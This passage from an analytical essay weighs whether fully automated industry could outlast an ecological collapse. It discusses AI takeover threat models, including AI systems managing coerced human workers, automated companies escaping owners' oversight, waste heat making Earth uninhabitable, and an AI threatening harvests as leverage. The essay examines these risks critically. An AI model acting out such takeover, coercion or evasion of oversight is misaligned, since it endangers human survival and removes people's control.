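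A partly automated industry might also recover from damage less well than today's. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that if robots had taken over repair work, trained people might be scarce after an attack on infrastructure. After an ecological collapse, the few remaining experts might starve while the robots still could not do the hardest repairs.

A system in control of the food would have a strong reason to protect those experts. Five percent of 50 million jobs is 2.5 million, and feeding that many people would take a tiny share of the world's grain. That number would fall as robots learned the remaining tasks. Cotra thinks thousands or hundreds of coerced or willing people would be especially important in a takeover, because an AI system could realistically manage a group of that size. Industry would stop depending on everyone else's survival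 well before it became fully self-sufficient.

#### After

Once robots could do every job, factories would run the same even if all the workers died. Premise 5 would then be true, and industry's survival would depend on its materials, the climate and whatever had caused the collapse.

It would be hard to know that this point had come. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. The only convincing test would be to run the whole chain without people for longer than its parts last, which for processors means at least five to seven years. Without that test, a remaining dependence on people might go unnoticed until, for example, a pump needed adjusting in the third year and the only person who knew how to do it had died.

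## Which causes of ecological collapse would also damage industry

Premise 6 is that whatever ruined the biosphere would not also ruin the factories. Whether that is true depends almost entirely on the cause. The table compares six causes, assuming that robots already do all the work. Most of its entries are judgements, because only pollution and wars between people have left much evidence.

| Cause | Speed | Harm to ecosystems | Harm to industry |
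|---|---|---|---|
| Automated companies use up land and water | Decades | Severe where they take farmland and rivers | Low, unless they run down something they all need |
| Waste heat from power plants | Ten years to several centuries, depending on growth | Severe, then nearly total | Low at first, then severe |
| Machines remake their surroundings to suit themselves | Unknown, probably centuries | Nearly total, if the argument is right | Low in theory |
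| Mirror bacteria, artificial microbes that living things might not resist | Unknown | Possibly severe | Very low |
| War on power grids and factories | Hours to months | Mostly local | Severe |
| War with long-lasting poisons or fallout | Days to spread, decades to fade | Severe where they land | Low to moderate |

### Companies that use up what people need

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story about a web of automated companies called the *production web*. It starts with software that does managers' jobs. Companies that automate make deals faster and drive out those that don't, until automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can operate by trading only with one another. For years, people benefit from cheap goods and generous payments to those who lose their jobs. By the time they see the danger,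 no one can shut down the companies' plants, because the plants are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, to show that competition could lead to the same outcome whichever jobs are automated first.

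Oxygen doesn't belong on that list, since burning all the world's fossil fuels would use less than 2% of it. Farmland is much more plausible. At the solar-farm output that Leger and colleagues assumed, covering all the world's cropland with panels would generate about 160 terawatts. That is eight times the 20 terawatts people now use from all energy sources, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. Companies would probably cover the deserts first because they are sunnier, but after a few more doublings they would expand onto farmland.

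AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares people's position to that of orangutans. Hardly anyone wishes orangutans harm, but people clear their forests because they want the land. The comparison fits the asymmetry claim, because a palm plantation doesn't need orangutans. But unlike orangutans, who don't own the plantations, people would own the automated companies, at least at first.

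Several readers of Critch's essay, some of them researchers on making AI do what people want, objected on these grounds. If food ran short, a company that really served its shareholders would work as hard to secure food for them as it did to secure copper. Competition needn't prevent this, because looking after people is cheap. Suppose that companies in general reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on its owners. If each company grows in proportion to what it reinvests, then by the time the whole economy is 10,000 times larger, that company's share of it will have shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

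10,000^(95/99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

It would have lost less than a third of its share over a period of enormous growth.

Critch replied that owners would give up control in small steps. A board would find that checking its automated chief executive's decisions slowed the company down, and would tell the system to stop asking for approval. Every board would wish the others had not done the same. The objectors answered that a system that refuses to return its owners' property is disobedient, so the fault lies in the system rather than the market.

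Their objection seems right about owners, but it applies much less to other people. Billions own no shares and would depend on governments or the owners' generosity.

Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives another reason why obedient machines might not be enough. Some of the people they obey might not mind human extinction. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, feel this way. In a scenario Critch calls *industrial dehumanization*, such people help grow an economy that serves machines, while industries that serve people, such as farming and health care, shrink, until pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict eventually kills everyone.

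Critch puts the chance of this at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems and die out that way. Most of the 50% is for a handover of control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. In 2021 Critch gave a similar outcome at least a 10% chance this century. Neither the 10% nor the 50% comes from a model, and the 50% depends on robots replacing human labour on roughly Cotra's timetable rather than Lee's. Critch proposes building up the industries that serve people, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive.

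This cause fits premise 6 fairly well. A company that runs short of copper pays more for it and looks for a substitute, but it has no similar reason to look after a wheat field. Companies could still damage one another through things nobody owns. For example, a mine that stripped the hills above a river would fill its neighbours' dams with silt. But a collapse this slow would give people time to build food factories, if they still controlled the necessary money, land and electricity.

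### Power plants and heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI much more capable than people to keep building power plants until the Earth is too hot for people, though not out of ill will. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a note on the book's website, lists speculative technologies that are their best guess at what physics allows, including using the oceans as coolant until they boil. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares expects even people in the remote Amazon or near the North Pole to die. Heat could kill people in such places even if the loss of the world's wheat fields might not.

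Solar panels mostly release heat that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat, and the planet must warm up until it radiates the extra energy into space. A paper quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 5.474 million exajoules a year, or about 173,000 terawatts. The Earth reflects about 30% of that and absorbs roughly 121,000 terawatts. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, and the Earth's surface now averages about 288 K (15 °C). If the greenhouse effect stayed the same, reaching a new temperature *T* would take:

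extra heat = 121,000 × ((T ÷ 288)⁴ − 1) terawatts

The table shows how far energy use would have to grow. The slower growth rate, tenfold per century, comes from Energy Central. The faster rate, doubling every year, is Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

| Average warming | Extra heat, in terawatts | Multiple of today's energy use | Time at ten times per century | Time at one doubling a year |
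|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 18,000 | 900 | 295 years | 10 years |
| 35 °C | 70,000 | 3,500 | 355 years | 12 years |
| 85 °C, to the boiling point of water | 220,000 | 11,000 | 404 years | 13 years |

The real climate would need less extra heat than this, perhaps less than half, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. But the sea would take years to warm near the surface and much longer at depth, so at the faster growth rate temperatures would lag well behind the power plants' heat output.

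#### What people and hardware can stand

People die of heat when the air is so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools them. The theoretical limit is a *wet-bulb temperature* (the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35 °C. In laboratory tests, healthy young adults began to overheat at a reading of around 31 °C. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that global warming of 11–12 °C would push most of the places where people now live past the theoretical limit. Harvests would fail sooner, since wheat and maize set few seeds if the air is much above 35 °C when they flower.

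Processors often run at 80 °C or more, but they have to shed their heat into something cooler. Some liquid-cooled servers accept water at 45 °C. Manufacturers generally design transformers for air no hotter than 40 °C, and operators have to reduce the load in hotter weather. Extreme warming would therefore impair much of today's equipment soon after it began to endanger people. Engineers could build equipment that tolerates more heat, since the electronics in oil-drilling tools work above 150 °C, but they would have to replace most of the world's hardware.

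Machines can thus tolerate perhaps 20 to 40 °C more warming than people, but growth could use up that margin quickly. Going from 10 °C of warming to 35 °C takes only four times as much energy, which growth would reach in two years at the faster rate or 60 at the slower one. The heat would kill people and spare industry only if growth stopped within that margin. A single system in charge of every power plant could plan to stop in time. Rival systems would find it harder, because each would get all the electricity from its next plant but only a share of the heat.

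#### Whether machines would produce that much heat

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. That is true only while chips stay equally efficient, and engineers have cut the energy used per calculation more than a billionfold since the 1940s. Computation could therefore grow for some time without producing much more heat, though so far people have used efficiency gains to compute more.

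Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts the steps that come before the heat but does not address the physics of heat itself. In the book's story, an AI takes over the world, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, that such factories might be very hard to invent, and that people or other AI systems might stop the takeover.

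Other critics think that machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much more energy. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who might like it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason to give up even that much sunlight. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a similar point, that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere.

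This answers the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't show that machines would overheat the Earth before moving their power plants into space. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, though a real rocket uses many times more. A kilogram of solar panels that produced 100 watts in space would generate that minimum in about a week. Machines might therefore move their power plants once heat began to interfere with their operation, which would be too late to save people.

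To spare people, an AI would also have to give up far more power while confined to the Earth. Holding the warming to 1 °C would limit new heat to about 1,700 terawatts, compared with 70,000 for 35 °C. The AI would give up nearly 98% of the power it could otherwise use, rather than less than a billionth. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is therefore stronger for this early period than the comparison with Arnault suggests, provided the AI wants as much power as it can get.

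### Landry's argument

The writer Forrest Landry argues that self-sufficient machines would eventually make the Earth unfit for life even if nobody, human or machine, intended it. Remmelt Ellen, who has explained the argument to AI researchers, calls it *substrate-needs convergence*. It has four steps:

1. Machines that maintain and replace themselves will vary, because parts wear, designs change and software learns.
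2. Variants that affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last and be copied will become more common.
3. Machines and living cells thrive in different conditions. Making silicon parts, for example, takes great heat and poisonous chemicals.
4. No control system can detect and correct all of the machines' effects on the world, so the drift towards conditions that suit machines will continue.

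Natural selection works this way on anything that varies and copies itself, so the second step is sound if the first is. The first is less certain, because computers can check a copied file bit by bit and a factory can compare each part with its design, so variation might be far rarer than among living things. Landry's side replies that checks catch only the differences someone thought to measure. Selection also needs many generations, and a system that planned ahead could redesign its machines much faster, in which case the result would depend on the system's goals.

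The third step has a bigger gap, because machines that need extreme conditions don't need them outdoors. A furnace for growing silicon crystals runs at over 1,400 °C in a building where people work in ordinary clothes, and heating one sealed chamber takes far less energy than heating a planet. Waste does escape, though, and here Landry has some evidence. The smelters at Norilsk killed the surrounding forest because releasing sulphur dioxide was cheaper than capturing it.

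Another objection is that machines would do better in space and could leave. Landry's defenders compare this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Leaving would take a large, coordinated investment, and in a population of competing machines, none could make that decision for the rest. This reply fails if one system controls all the others.

Even if Landry is right, industry might not survive the change. Selection favours whatever spreads, even when it harms the population. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of the lichen they ate in winter. Three years later only 42 were left. Machines that competed to copy themselves could ruin their supplies in the same way. Nobody has tested this on machines, because no population of self-sufficient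 machines exists.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists, including some who had earlier hoped to make one, warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe.

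Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror infection. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought doing so was at least ten years away. Their evidence comes from isolated molecules and ordinary bacteria, so they can't be sure how a whole mirror organism would behave. Some biologists doubt it would find enough food outside a laboratory.

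This cause fits premise 6 best of those in the table, because steel and silicon can't be infected. A self-sufficient industry would lose its natural rubber and castor oil, but its power plants and factories would be undamaged.

### War among AI systems

No AI systems have fought a war with each other, so any account of how they would do it rests on reasoning rather than evidence. Critch's 2021 essay describes two kinds of war. In a *flash war*, a malfunction sets off two countries' automatic systems, which answer any attack with total retaliation. In a *slow war*, each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other's citizens, until nobody is left. A slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

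Computers and their electricity supply would be obvious targets in either kind of war. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, half of its peak demand the previous winter. Ukrainian farmers still harvested more than 50 million tonnes of grain that year. A worldwide war of this kind would produce nearly the opposite of what the asymmetry claim describes, with industry in ruins and most ecosystems surviving. Many people would still starve for lack of factory-made fertiliser. Soot from burning cities could also dim the sunlight enough to ruin harvests.

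Contamination does the opposite. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities moved everyone out of the surrounding area and farming there ended. But the power station's other reactors went back into service, and the last ran until 2000, with staff who commuted from a new town. The damage to life was less simple than the table suggests, because wolves and deer have flourished there without people. Radiation also disabled several of the robots sent to clear debris from the station's roof, and thousands of men had to finish the work by hand. Persistent poisons would be a clearer example, since a chemical can make a harvest inedible without affecting a transformer.

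#### Reasons to spare the biosphere

Human armies have reasons not to destroy the living world around them: they eat what it produces, they hope to keep the land, and they fear retaliation. After the American use of herbicides in Vietnam, governments also agreed in 1977 to ban methods of war that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. A combatant that didn't need the biosphere would have no reason to spare it for food, and perhaps none to spare it for the sake of keeping the land.

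It's hard to say how much that would matter, because people have sometimes ruined land they needed. In June 1938, Chinese commanders broke the dykes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese army. By most estimates, the flood and the famine and disease that followed killed hundreds of thousands of their own people.

An AI system indifferent to the biosphere could also hold it hostage. Suppose one system has human allies and its rival has none. The rival could threaten to poison the harvest to get its way, and the threat would be believable because the rival would lose very little by carrying it out. The first system could threaten power plants in return, but threatening crops would have little effect. This is a deduction from what each side could lose, and nobody has observed it between machines.

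Human allies could restrain a system in a slow war if it still wanted their help or had promised to protect them. In a flash war, they might not hear about the decision until it was too late.

Reliance on human labour is a stronger restraint, but it protects only the people the system needs and their sources of food. Stored grain could feed those people for decades, so a combatant might accept the loss of the world's farms long before it could do without human workers.

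A system might also be unsure whether it needed the biosphere. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 5% chance that its industry depends on a living input it has overlooked, and that losing that input would be as bad as losing the war. A weapon that ruined ecosystems would then be worth using only if it raised the chance of victory by more than five percentage points. This risk would deter much careless destruction, but it wouldn't deter a system that was about to lose.

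The system could also reduce the risk with little effort by testing substitutes before the war and keeping samples of anything it might want later. People already store crop seeds in a similar way. The seed vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen holds more than 1.3 million samples in a frozen mountainside. A combatant with a store like that, and a few greenhouses for growing rubber, would lose much less if everything outdoors died.
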